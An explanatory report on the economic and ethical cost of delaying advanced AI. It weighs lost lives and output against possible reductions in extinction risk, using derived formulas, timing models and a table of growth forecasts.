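# The Benefits of Advanced AI and the Cost of Delaying It

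## What it means to put a price on delaying AI

The cost of delaying AI is the value people lose when the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence reach them a year later than they otherwise would. "Advanced AI" means systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. If such systems speed up medical research and economic growth, as their developers expect, then some people will die or stay poor while they wait. The same systems might also cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, and slower development might make that less likely. Economists and philosophers try to estimate the cost of delay so that they can compare it with the possible reduction in risk.

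People who favour speed point to the deaths already happening without advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts these at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, and argues that AI far beyond human ability could cure the diseases and slow the ageing behind most of them. Those who favour caution focus on the chance that everyone dies, which the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little.

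Both camps can accept the same facts and still disagree. Suppose a one-year slowdown would cut the probability of extinction from 50% to 49%. About eight billion people are alive, so the slowdown would save 80 million lives on average. Waiting a year would lose at most 62 million lives, and fewer if AI could not have prevented every death. These numbers are fairly close for someone who counts only deaths among people now alive. But Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if everyone who might live in the future also counts, a one-point cut in existential risk justifies a delay of more than ten million years.

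Some of the disagreement is factual, though, and no choice of units will resolve it. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) thinks that the probability of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly lower it, because technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safe through wide use.

The question has become practical because developers now propose to slow down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.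 By November, Amodei was proposing legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still rejected a halt.

### Four choices that go by the name of slowing down

*Forgoing* advanced AI means never building it. *Delay*, in the strict sense, means getting the same benefits, all later by the same amount of time. *Stretching* means spreading the same progress over more years, which delays later benefits more than earlier ones. A *frontier pause* stops the training of more capable models while firms, hospitals and laboratories keep adopting existing ones.

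A hypothetical timetable shows how much these differ. Suppose wider use of existing models would bring one benefit in two years, and models that nobody has trained yet would bring two more, one in four years and the other in eight.

| Choice | Benefit from existing models | First benefit from new models | Second benefit from new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
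| Delay of one year | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
| Stretching by a quarter | Year 2.5 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| Frontier pause of one year | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
| Forgoing advanced AI | Year 2 | Never | Never |

The losses from delay, stretching and the pause are the same in the middle column but differ in the others. Stretching causes small losses at first and larger ones later, which matters if the largest benefits, such as treatments for ageing, come last. It is also closest to what Amodei means by "pacing", a slower rate of improvement with no halt to training.

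A frontier pause would preserve the early benefits of AI, which may be large. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, forecasts that economic growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if basic AI intelligence stopped at its 2027 level, as people kept adapting the technology to new uses. US growth has averaged about 2% for 150 years. If the forecast is even roughly right, it would be a mistake to count all of AI's benefits as lost under a frontier pause.

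The most damaging mistake in this argument is to confuse delaying AI with forgoing it. Bostrom's 2026 paper opens by comparing launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence lowered their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds. An immediate launch therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This figure is a *risk cutoff*, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which a model still favours building AI over never building it. It doesn't tell us whether to wait a year. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient facing a dangerous operation, who may be wise to wait for a better surgeon even though refusing surgery for ever would be foolish. The paper uses a separate set of models for timing.

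A delay can also become permanent by accident. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would scare off the investors whose surge of money drives AI progress, and that the momentum would be hard to restore. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget about a technology that valuable. Even a small risk matters, though. If never having advanced AI were a hundred times as bad as waiting one year for it, a 1% chance that a pause became permanent would roughly double the expected loss from a one-year pause. But wolajacy also expects computer chips to keep improving steadily after the investors leave, so the result looks to me more like a long delay than a permanent loss.

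### Units for counting the loss

The simplest unit is a death, but counting deaths gives the same weight to the death of a 90-year-old as to that of a nine-year-old. Counting *life-years* corrects for this. A drug that keeps a woman alive from 70 to 80 adds ten life-years. If illness makes each of those years worth four fifths of a healthy one, the drug adds eight *quality-adjusted life-years*.

Economists compare longer lives with higher incomes by converting both into money, usually through the *value of a statistical life*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea with a group of 100,000 people. Suppose each would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay for small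 reductions in risk, not the price they would put on their own certain death.

Work on the economics of AI risk usually values a statistical life at about $10 million, but official values have risen above that. The US Department of Transportation adjusts the value in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) every year for prices and incomes, and has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025.

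In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) converts the $10 million into a value for one year of life. A typical 40-year-old American might live 40 more years, so each year is worth about $250,000. The paper puts average consumption at about $40,000 per person per year, so a year of life is worth roughly six *consumption-years*, where one consumption-year is what an average person now consumes in a year. On this scale, raising someone's consumption by half for twelve years is worth about as much as one more year of life, if we ignore for now that extra money matters less to people who already have plenty.

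The same values can be used to put a price on safety. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. The paper finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

The later paper puts US consumption per person at $56,000 in 2023. The multiple of six still roughly holds with that figure, provided the Department of Transportation's value is from the same year. That value was $13.2 million in 2023, or $330,000 for each of 40 years, which is 5.9 times $56,000.

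It is less clear that any of these values apply to large risks. They come from choices such as buying a safer car or taking a dangerous job, which change the chance of death by a tiny amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million a person, nearly twelve years of US output per head. Most people could not pay that. For risks of this size, the figure is better read as a way of weighing years of life against consumption than as an amount anyone would pay.

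### Counting later benefits for less

A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less the longer it is delayed. At 3%, a benefit worth 100 today counts for about 97 if it comes next year and 31 if it comes in 40 years. At 2% the 40-year figure is 45, and at 7% it is 7.

Governments use rates across this whole range. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 federal rates of 3% for consumption and 7% for investment with a uniform 2%, and the Trump administration then restored the 2003 guidance, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the research group EDGI. A benefit 40 years away is worth almost seven times as much at 2% as at 7%, so the choice of rate can affect an estimate more than careful work on everything else.

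An ordinary discount rate partly reflects the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. Models of AI timing usually count deaths directly, so Bostrom leaves this chance out of the discount rate to avoid counting it twice. The rest is pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it is later. In Bostrom's models, this preference usually favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries of extra life that AI might bring, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight. But it can favour an earlier launch if life after AI would be much better than life now.

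### Whose interests count

A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. In practice that means people alive today, because a policy as large as slowing AI would change who meets whom and when they have children. Almost everyone born later would therefore be a different person than if AI had not been slowed. An *impersonal view* also counts the interests of people whose existence depends on which choice people make.

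The ten-million-year figure comes from the impersonal view. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if a civilisation could flourish for even one billion, raising the chance of that future by one percentage point is worth ten million years of it, far longer than any delay anyone is considering. On the person-affecting view, Bostrom argued in the same paper, preventing extinction still matters a great deal but no longer overrides everything else. People now alive gain from a long future only if they survive to see it, so they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age first against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and speed matters too.

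Barnett makes a different objection to the impersonal argument. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and could build a civilisation of their own. Extinction by AI would then be a disaster for eight billion people, but the universe may still have a valuable future. This objection depends on whether such a civilisation would have any value, and in particular on whether its members would be conscious. Barnett thinks that doubts about this rest on a confusion about consciousness, but people who have those doubts can keep the original argument.

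Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses only the person-affecting view, which drew much of the criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom replied in the comments under the paper's forum version that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it may be one component of a more plausible view.

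### From a cost to a comparison

A cost of delay, however large, cannot settle whether to wait, because it leaves out how much waiting would reduce the risk. A year of delay that loses 62 million lives is well worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and a terrible waste if it doesn't lower the risk at all. The useful number is the *break-even risk reduction*, which is how many percentage points one year of delay must take off the probability of AI catastrophe for the benefit to equal the cost. People who disagree about the danger can still agree that they need to find out whether a year of delay would reduce the risk by that much.

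Barnett, who wants AI to go faster, would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, or 0.1 points per year. The smallest cut he would accept for a year's delay therefore lies between 0.1 and 10 percentage points, and it depends mostly on how much good he expects AI to do in the lost year.

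## A formula for the cost of one year of delay

The model in *The A.I. Dilemma* compares using advanced AI with never using it. Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered, but leaves that option out of the model. The model can still be used to calculate the loss from a year of delay, because it includes a value for ordinary life, a value for the longer and richer life after AI, and a way of adding both up over time. The derivation below is new to this report, so it shows every step and checks the result in three ways.

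### Valuing life after AI

Jones values a year of life by how much the person consumes. Set average consumption today to 1 and let curvature, written γ, be 2. A year at consumption c is then worth

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

At today's consumption this comes to 6, in line with the earlier estimate that a year of life is worth six consumption-years. Doubling consumption raises the value only to 6.5, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Near today's level, 1% more consumption adds about 0.01, so one unit of value is one consumption-year. A later section compares other curvatures.

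With AI, the value of future years shrinks at a combined rate R = r + m1. The yearly death rate after AI arrives, m1, is included because some of the people now alive will have died by those years. The discount rate, r, is time preference minus the birth rate. Jones subtracts births because new people keep joining the total, and sets r at 1%. Someone who counts only people now alive and discounts their future at 1% a year would use the same number.

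The rest needs one fact from school algebra: a flow that starts at 1 a year and shrinks steadily at a rate x adds up to 1/x. At 2% a year, for example, it adds up to 50. The 7 in the formula shrinks at R, so it adds up to 7/R. The 1/c that is subtracted from it shrinks faster, because consumption also grows at the post-AI rate g1. The value of the whole post-AI path, per person now alive, is therefore

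V = 7/R − 1/(R + g1)

### Moving the date back

Suppose AI could arrive today but comes a year later instead. People live one more ordinary year, worth 6. The post-AI path loses a fraction r + m0 of its value, because it starts later and some people die before it does. Against that, people are richer by g0, the ordinary growth rate, when AI does arrive. Write G for the value of proportionally higher consumption at every date after AI. A 1% rise in consumption removes about 1% of the 1/c term, so G is the total of that term, 1/(R + g1). Putting these together,

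Cost = (r + m0) × V − 6 − g0 × G

The post-AI path obeys a similar equation. What it loses in a year through discounting and deaths must equal the value people enjoy in that year plus the gain from being richer at the end of it:

R × V = 6 + g1 × G

Using this to replace the 6 in the cost equation removes most of the terms. For any curvature above 1, the result is

**Cost of one year's delay = (m0 − m1) × V + (g1 − g0) / (R + (γ − 1) × g1)**

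The first term covers mortality. During the year of delay, extra people die at the rate m0 − m1, and each loses a post-AI future worth V. The second term covers growth. A year of slower growth leaves consumption lower by g1 − g0 at every later date. Dividing by R + (γ − 1) × g1 adds up those losses, which matter less as time passes and people get richer.

Strictly, this is the derivative of total value with respect to the arrival date. For a delay as short as a year, it is close to the actual change in total value.

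### A worked example

Jones's own middle case supplies the numbers. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%. With r at 1%, R is 1.5%, so

V = 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458 consumption-years

The mortality term is 0.005 × 458, or about 2.3. The growth term is 0.08/0.115, or about 0.7. A year's delay therefore loses each person about 3.0 consumption-years, as much as losing half a year of life. At Jones's figure of $40,000 for average consumption, the loss is nearly $120,000 per person.

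More than three quarters of the cost comes from delaying a fall in mortality of half a percentage point, even though growth also quintuples. In this model, someone whose consumption doubles gains half a unit of utility a year, while someone who avoids death keeps at least six. Growth would account for a larger share of the cost if the utility function were less curved.

The formula passes all three checks. The first confirms V. Without AI, the same welfare function gives a future worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325 consumption-years, so the risk cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29.0%, the same figure Jones reports for this case. The second tests the cost of delay by adding up two futures directly, one where AI arrives now and one where it arrives in exactly one year. They differ by 2.95 consumption-years, against 2.99 from the formula. The third uses a different model, Bostrom's, and requires the existing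 risk of catastrophe, which is introduced below.

### The cut in risk that pays for a year

A catastrophe that kills everyone destroys V. Lowering its probability by one percentage point is therefore worth 1% of 458, or about 4.6 consumption-years per person. A year of delay costs 3.0. If the risk is small to begin with, the break-even risk reduction is

2.99/458 = 0.65 percentage points

The mortality term contributes 0.50 of those points and the growth term 0.15. V, the value of a statistical life, cancels out of the mortality term, so that term equals the fall in the yearly death rate. The threshold is therefore much less sensitive than the dollar cost to disputes about V.

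The formula also explains why a much cruder calculation gives a similar result. In the comments under Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Barnett used the world's death rate before the pandemic, about 0.7% a year, as the threshold that the benefit of a one-year pause would have to exceed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with this threshold for people who mostly care about those now alive. In terms of the formula, Barnett assumed that AI would prevent every death and ignored growth. The baseline assumes that AI prevents half of a slightly higher death rate and adds something for growth, so the two results are close partly by luck.

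Kokotajlo and Barnett agreed on how large a reduction in risk would justify a pause, but this did not settle whether a pause would achieve it. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so a cut that large would have to remove nearly all of it. But even one percentage point would be enough to justify the pause, so Barnett could reject Kokotajlo's estimate and still favour it.

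A model with a different structure gives losses of a similar size. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's simpler model, in which AI adds a little extinction risk each year people use it. Houlden assumes that growth is 30% a year while the AI runs, and that a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. Across the cases Houlden tried, the pause's effect on the value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. In the baseline above, a six-month delay would reduce V by about 0.33% before counting any gain in safety. Houlden's AI doesn't lengthen lives, so all of the loss in that model comes from delayed growth.

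In Houlden's model, the pause was worthwhile only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. With low curvature, people want to run the AI for much longer, so they benefit from the lower yearly risk over more years. The formula instead assumes a one-time risk, so a year of safety work reduces it only once, at launch.

### When the risk is already large

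So far the postponed benefits have been almost certain to arrive. Suppose instead that launching AI today would kill everyone with probability p. Delay then costs less, because there is only a 1 − p chance that the benefits would have come at all. There is also a p chance that the launch would have ended everyone's life, in which case waiting gives them one more ordinary year, worth 6. The break-even risk reduction becomes

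[(1 − p) × Cost − p × 6] / V

| Risk if AI launches now | Cut that one year of delay must buy |
|---|---|
| Near zero | 0.65 points |
| 5% | 0.55 points |
| 10% | 0.46 points |
| 20% | 0.26 points |
| 30% | 0.06 points |
| 33% | None |

If the risk is 10%, the extra year of ordinary life lowers the threshold about twice as much as the uncertainty of the benefits does. If the risk is above 33%, waiting a year is better than launching now even if nobody makes any progress on safety. People who expect a high risk from AI therefore need less faith in safety research to support a delay.

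The 33% cutoff is slightly higher than Jones's 29% cutoff for never using AI. If the risk stayed at 31% forever, launching now would be better than launching next year, but never launching would be better than both. This is because ordinary growth makes people richer even without AI, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from faster growth. The gamble therefore looks worse each decade, and comparing only this year with next misses most of that change.

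Bostrom's simplest timing model is a good third check because it avoids this complication. It counts life-years with no discounting and no growth, and AI lowers the death rate from 2.5% a year to about 0.07%, so the formula above reduces to m0 − m1 − p × m0. Setting this equal to the yearly fall in risk gives exactly the launch date Bostrom derives. At zero risk, the threshold is 2.4 percentage points a year, far above the baseline because AI saves so much more life. The threshold reaches zero at a risk of 97%, which is also Bostrom's cutoff for never launching. The two cutoffs coincide because ordinary life doesn't change while people wait.

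The threshold can also show roughly when to stop waiting. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. When the risk is 20%, the next year of work lowers it by two percentage points, many times the 0.26 needed. When the risk is about 5.5%, another year lowers it by 0.55 points, which is barely enough to justify the delay under the baseline assumptions. Waiting longer would still make AI safer, but people would lose more than they gained.

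### Binder's rule and the danger of waiting

The best-known simple timing rule is Binder's, from 2021. Bostrom describes it as a trade-off between the one-off risk from superintelligence and the background risk, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, that builds up while people wait. In Binder's model, an aligned superintelligence would end the background risk. Under this rule, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch rises each year by a larger proportion than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that background chance is 0.1%, and a year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, waiting is clearly right.

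Binder counts only the probability of reaching a good long-term future, giving no weight to individual deaths along the way or to an extra year of ordinary life. In the formula, this means replacing the fall in the death rate with the background risk of extinction, dropping the growth term and setting the 6 to zero. The break-even risk reduction is then (1 − p) × 0.1 percentage points, about a sixth of the baseline when p is small. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile under Binder's rule until the risk falls to about 1%, rather than 5.5%.

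At very high risks, though, Binder's rule is more willing to launch. Its threshold falls as p rises but never reaches zero. Under the rule, a world with constant background risk is bound to end eventually and has no value in the meantime, so launching AI with any chance of success is better than never launching it. If ordinary life has some value, a large enough risk from AI makes it better to wait and keep that value.

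Jones points out that, for an individual, ordinary mortality and extinction risk are in the same units and only their sum matters, so one calculation can include both. If AI would also remove a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the baseline threshold would rise from 0.65 to 0.75 percentage points.

Some of the danger during a delay may come from AI itself. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, updates Binder and Bostrom's rule for a pause partway through development, when fairly dangerous models are already running. Under the updated rule, a month of waiting lowers risk if the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by all the remaining danger, exceeds the danger of using the current model for that month.

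Gan's main scenario takes its 75% probability of catastrophe under full-speed development from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At the start of the scenario's 18 months, a month of ordinary safety research lowers that probability by about three percentage points, and a year-long pause with research continuing at its usual rate would lower it to 40%. By month 16, a pause adds risk because the current model has become dangerous and little development remains for new research to make safer.

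If those numbers were right, an early pause would clear the baseline threshold by a very wide margin. But they rest on the forecasters' judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. If the research doesn't lower it at all, pausing only prolongs exposure to the risk. Gan also reports customers' losses from slower AI separately and doesn't convert them into risk. One way to convert them is to divide the cost of delay by V.

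### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that AI arrives on a single date. Bostrom's models do the same. He accepts that there may be no single moment of arrival, but expects the main trade-offs to apply to a gradual launch too. Assuming a single date can overstate the loss from pausing frontier AI development. If existing models delivered half of the fall in death rates despite the pause, the mortality term would drop from 2.3 to about 1.1 consumption-years.

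The example also assumes that AI arrives today. If it were ten years away, a year's delay would cost about 2.3 consumption-years, valued today, instead of 3.0. The break-even risk reduction would fall only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.62 percentage points, because the catastrophe would also be ten years away.

The formula also assumes constant rates, but nobody should expect 10% growth for ever. This simplification matters little at a curvature of 2. If growth ran at 10% for twenty years and then returned to 2%, the growth term would fall only from 0.70 to 0.63, because most of the loss comes early, before people are very rich. The assumption that death rates halve on the day AI arrives matters more. If they halved ten years later, the mortality term would be about 1.9.

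The assumption that everyone gets the same benefits worries me most. Jones observes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them. The formula gives the same result if their incomes and death rates improve as fast as everyone else's. The break-even risk reduction is 0.81 percentage points for someone who consumes half the average and 0.58 for someone who consumes twice the average. But someone the benefits would never reach loses nothing from delay and still faces the full risk of extinction, so for them any reduction in that risk justifies waiting a year.

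The baseline also doesn't work for the very poor. Below a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, 7 − 1/c is negative, which would mean that life isn't worth living. Many people live on less than that and plainly think otherwise. Jones chose the numbers to fit an average American, so the three consumption-years are an estimate for someone like that, not for the world.

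## Lost output and the range of growth forecasts

Jones assumed the worked example's 10% growth rate for a thought experiment. Actual forecasts range from almost no extra growth to 30% a year or more, and the output lost to a year's delay differs by a factor of about 400 across these forecasts.

### Why one slow year has a lasting cost

Suppose an economy produces 100 today. With AI it would grow by 10% and produce 110 next year. If AI comes a year late, the economy grows by the ordinary 2% and produces 102, so the first year's loss is 8% of today's output. While both economies then grow at 10%, the delayed one stays about 7% smaller, and the gap in dollars widens every year. If AI raised growth only to 3%, the first year's loss would be 1% of today's output and the delayed economy would stay about 1% smaller.

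World output will pass $128 trillion in 2026, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts compiled in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). An 8% loss would therefore be about $10 trillion in the first year and $24 trillion in the tenth, with a ten-year total of $163 trillion before discounting. If growth were 3% instead of 10%, the loss would be $1.3 trillion in the first year and about $15 trillion over ten years.

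These figures use market exchange rates, which understate the output of poor countries because prices there are lower. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) adjusts for these price differences and puts this year's world output at $223 trillion. On that basis, the first year's loss at 8% is nearly $18 trillion.

Growth would rise gradually rather than jump from 2% to 10% overnight, but the lost output can still be estimated simply. In any given year, an economy delayed by one year is where the undelayed economy was a year earlier, plus the year of ordinary growth it had during the delay. Its output is therefore lower by roughly the undelayed economy's growth in the latest year minus ordinary growth. If AI has raised growth from 2% to 5% by 2040, a one-year delay leaves output in 2040 about 3% lower.

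This makes it easy to turn a growth forecast into an estimate of lost output. The calculations below take 2% as ordinary growth, roughly the American average. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF expects the world economy to grow faster, by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, but the loss depends only on the extra growth from AI. Most of the forecasts are for the United States, and applying them to the whole world assumes that AI would speed up other economies just as much. That is generous, since the IMF finds that many low-income countries currently have little connection to the AI boom.

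### Forecasts that add up tasks

The best-known low estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 added up the savings AI would bring on individual tasks. His method multiplies the share of work that AI can affect by the fraction of that work where using AI would be profitable, and then by the saving in labour costs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report his result as about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Acemoglu thought that most of the affected tasks were of low value or that AI could not yet do them reliably. On this estimate, a year's delay would cost the world about $90 billion in the first year, or $11 a person.

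Other economists soon got larger numbers from similar methods. In 2024, Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. The OECD estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points for labour productivity in the countries most exposed to AI. But a 2025 projection with the Penn Wharton Budget Model is even lower than Acemoglu's in the long run, at less than 0.04 points a year.

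The most important input is how much time AI saves, and newer experiments have raised that estimate a great deal. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that workers using AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it, and that each year of progress in the models cut task time by another 8%. At that rate, a task would take 66% as long in five years as it does with current models. Using these savings in a task-based calculation gives productivity growth of about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. A year's delay would then lose $2.3 trillion in output, about 26 times as much as on Acemoglu's estimate.

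The higher figure is more up to date, but it depends on firms finding automation profitable wherever it is possible, and on savings measured in consulting, data analysis and management carrying over to other work exposed to AI. The lower figure covers the AI of 2024 and the decade after it. Neither figure includes AI that speeds up research or replaces workers altogether, so neither is much help in estimating the cost of delaying systems that could do most intellectual work.

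### When output can buy more workers

In an ordinary economy, building more machines eventually adds little output because there are not enough people to use them. AI that could replace people would remove this limit. Suppose a dollar spent on AI workers and their equipment produced a dollar of output every year, and society reinvested 30 cents of each dollar of output. Output would then grow by 30% a year, before allowing for wear and tear. If the AI workers also did research that made their successors cheaper, growth would keep accelerating.

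Epoch AI, a research group, built this loop into *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run online. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. Users set how easily AI can substitute for people, how fast firms can build new capacity and what full automation would require, so the model produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast.

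Two of GATE's simplifications probably make delay look too expensive. First, it assumes an all-knowing planner chooses how much to invest, while real investors hesitate because they don't know what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI offers an optional setting for this uncertainty and expects it to slow investment. Second, GATE leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI. An economy waiting for AI would therefore improve more slowly in the model than in reality, which makes the wait look more costly.

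The figure most often given for explosive growth is 30% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach this rate or higher by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares this scenario with several milder ones. At 30% growth, a year's delay would lose about 28% of today's output, or $36 trillion. Even people who take explosive growth seriously are far from sure it will happen. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of it by 2100 at about even, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

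The same comparison includes a scenario from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. A good growth forecast is therefore not evidence that AI is safe.

### Weak links

Most economists doubt that growth could explode soon, because production needs many kinds of work and AI may not be able to do all of them. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the tasks AI can't do "weak links". In its model, the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks, which measures how well more of one can make up for less of another, is below 1. This makes every task essential, so total output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited.

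For example, suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between them. If machines do one task in unlimited quantities and people go on doing the others as before, total output rises by only 11%. Automating five tasks doubles output, and automating nine raises it tenfold. The gains are larger if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, but output stays limited until machines can do all ten.

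Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data going back to 1950. They find that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so most productivity growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. A pause that stopped all new automation would therefore put part of the usual 2% growth at risk, as well as the extra growth from advanced AI.

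If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. A one-year delay would then leave output in 2075 about 0.5% lower, with smaller losses before that. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. A one-year delay would then imply an infinite loss of output in the final year, which is a good reason not to take the end of that path literally.

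Critics think the slow forecast underestimates growth. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, and cites Jones and Tonetti's paper for the prediction that AI will make output 4% higher by 2040. That is less than 0.3 points of extra growth a year, so a year's delay would mean about $360 billion in lost output. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor notes that the paper's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner.

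The dispute depends mainly on the last few tasks. In the model, people can invent new ways of doing a task, as when a tractor replaced an ox, but every task still has to be done. If firms can redesign their products to avoid the tasks that AI does badly, the weak links will hold growth back less. If people insist on human judges, nurses or managers, those links could remain long after machines can do the work.

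Weak links also affect how the benefits of AI compare with its risks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that large gains will not come until machines can do nearly everything, whereas damage to a single link can cause a disaster. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system. If the dangers come before most of the benefits, a delay in the early years sacrifices little output for whatever safety it provides.

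### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) about American economic growth. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. Most official forecasts for the period to 2030 were about 2%. AI experts also expected 2.5% in the five years to 2030, but 3% in the five years to 2050.

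The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progressed so quickly that by 2030 it surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks and could finish years of research in months or days. Even then, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, while superforecasters expected 4% and AI experts 5.3%. On those figures, a year's delay costs between 1.5% and 3.3% of output.

The economists' main reason was that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

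Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They answered before the acceleration that Amodei describes, and might give a higher figure now. That would have a limited effect on their growth forecasts, because the survey found that experts disagree mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy and much less about how soon it will exist.

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | World output lost in the first year |
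|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | $90 billion |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern, by 2075 | 0.5 | $640 billion |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' overall forecast | 0.5 | $640 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 | $640 billion to $1.7 trillion |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI, by 2050 | 1.5 | $1.9 trillion |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 1.8 | $2.3 trillion |
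| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, rapid AI, by 2050 | 3.3 | $4.2 trillion |
| Jones's thought experiment | 8 | $10 trillion |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case, by 2040 | 11 | $14 trillion |
| Aschenbrenner | 28 | $36 trillion |

The dollar figures apply each forecast to an economy of today's size, even where the faster growth would come decades from now.

Median forecasts are a poor guide to the average loss. Someone who sees a 5% chance of 30% growth and otherwise expects no extra growth should expect AI to add 1.4 points on average, nearly three times the 0.5 points in the economists' overall forecast. A small chance of explosive growth can therefore outweigh everything else in the estimate when the loss is measured in dollars, though much of that money would go to people who would already be very rich by today's standards and have less use for it.

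### Clancy's trillion dollars

In 2026, Matt Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, valued a far smaller change in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*. He supposes that US growth rises from 2% to 2.1% for one year and then falls back. Output per person is about $90,000, so the extra tenth of a percentage point is worth $90 a person. Americans keep that gain every year afterwards because growth resumes from a higher level. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years. Ninety dollars a year over 25 years for 340 million people comes to $765 billion.

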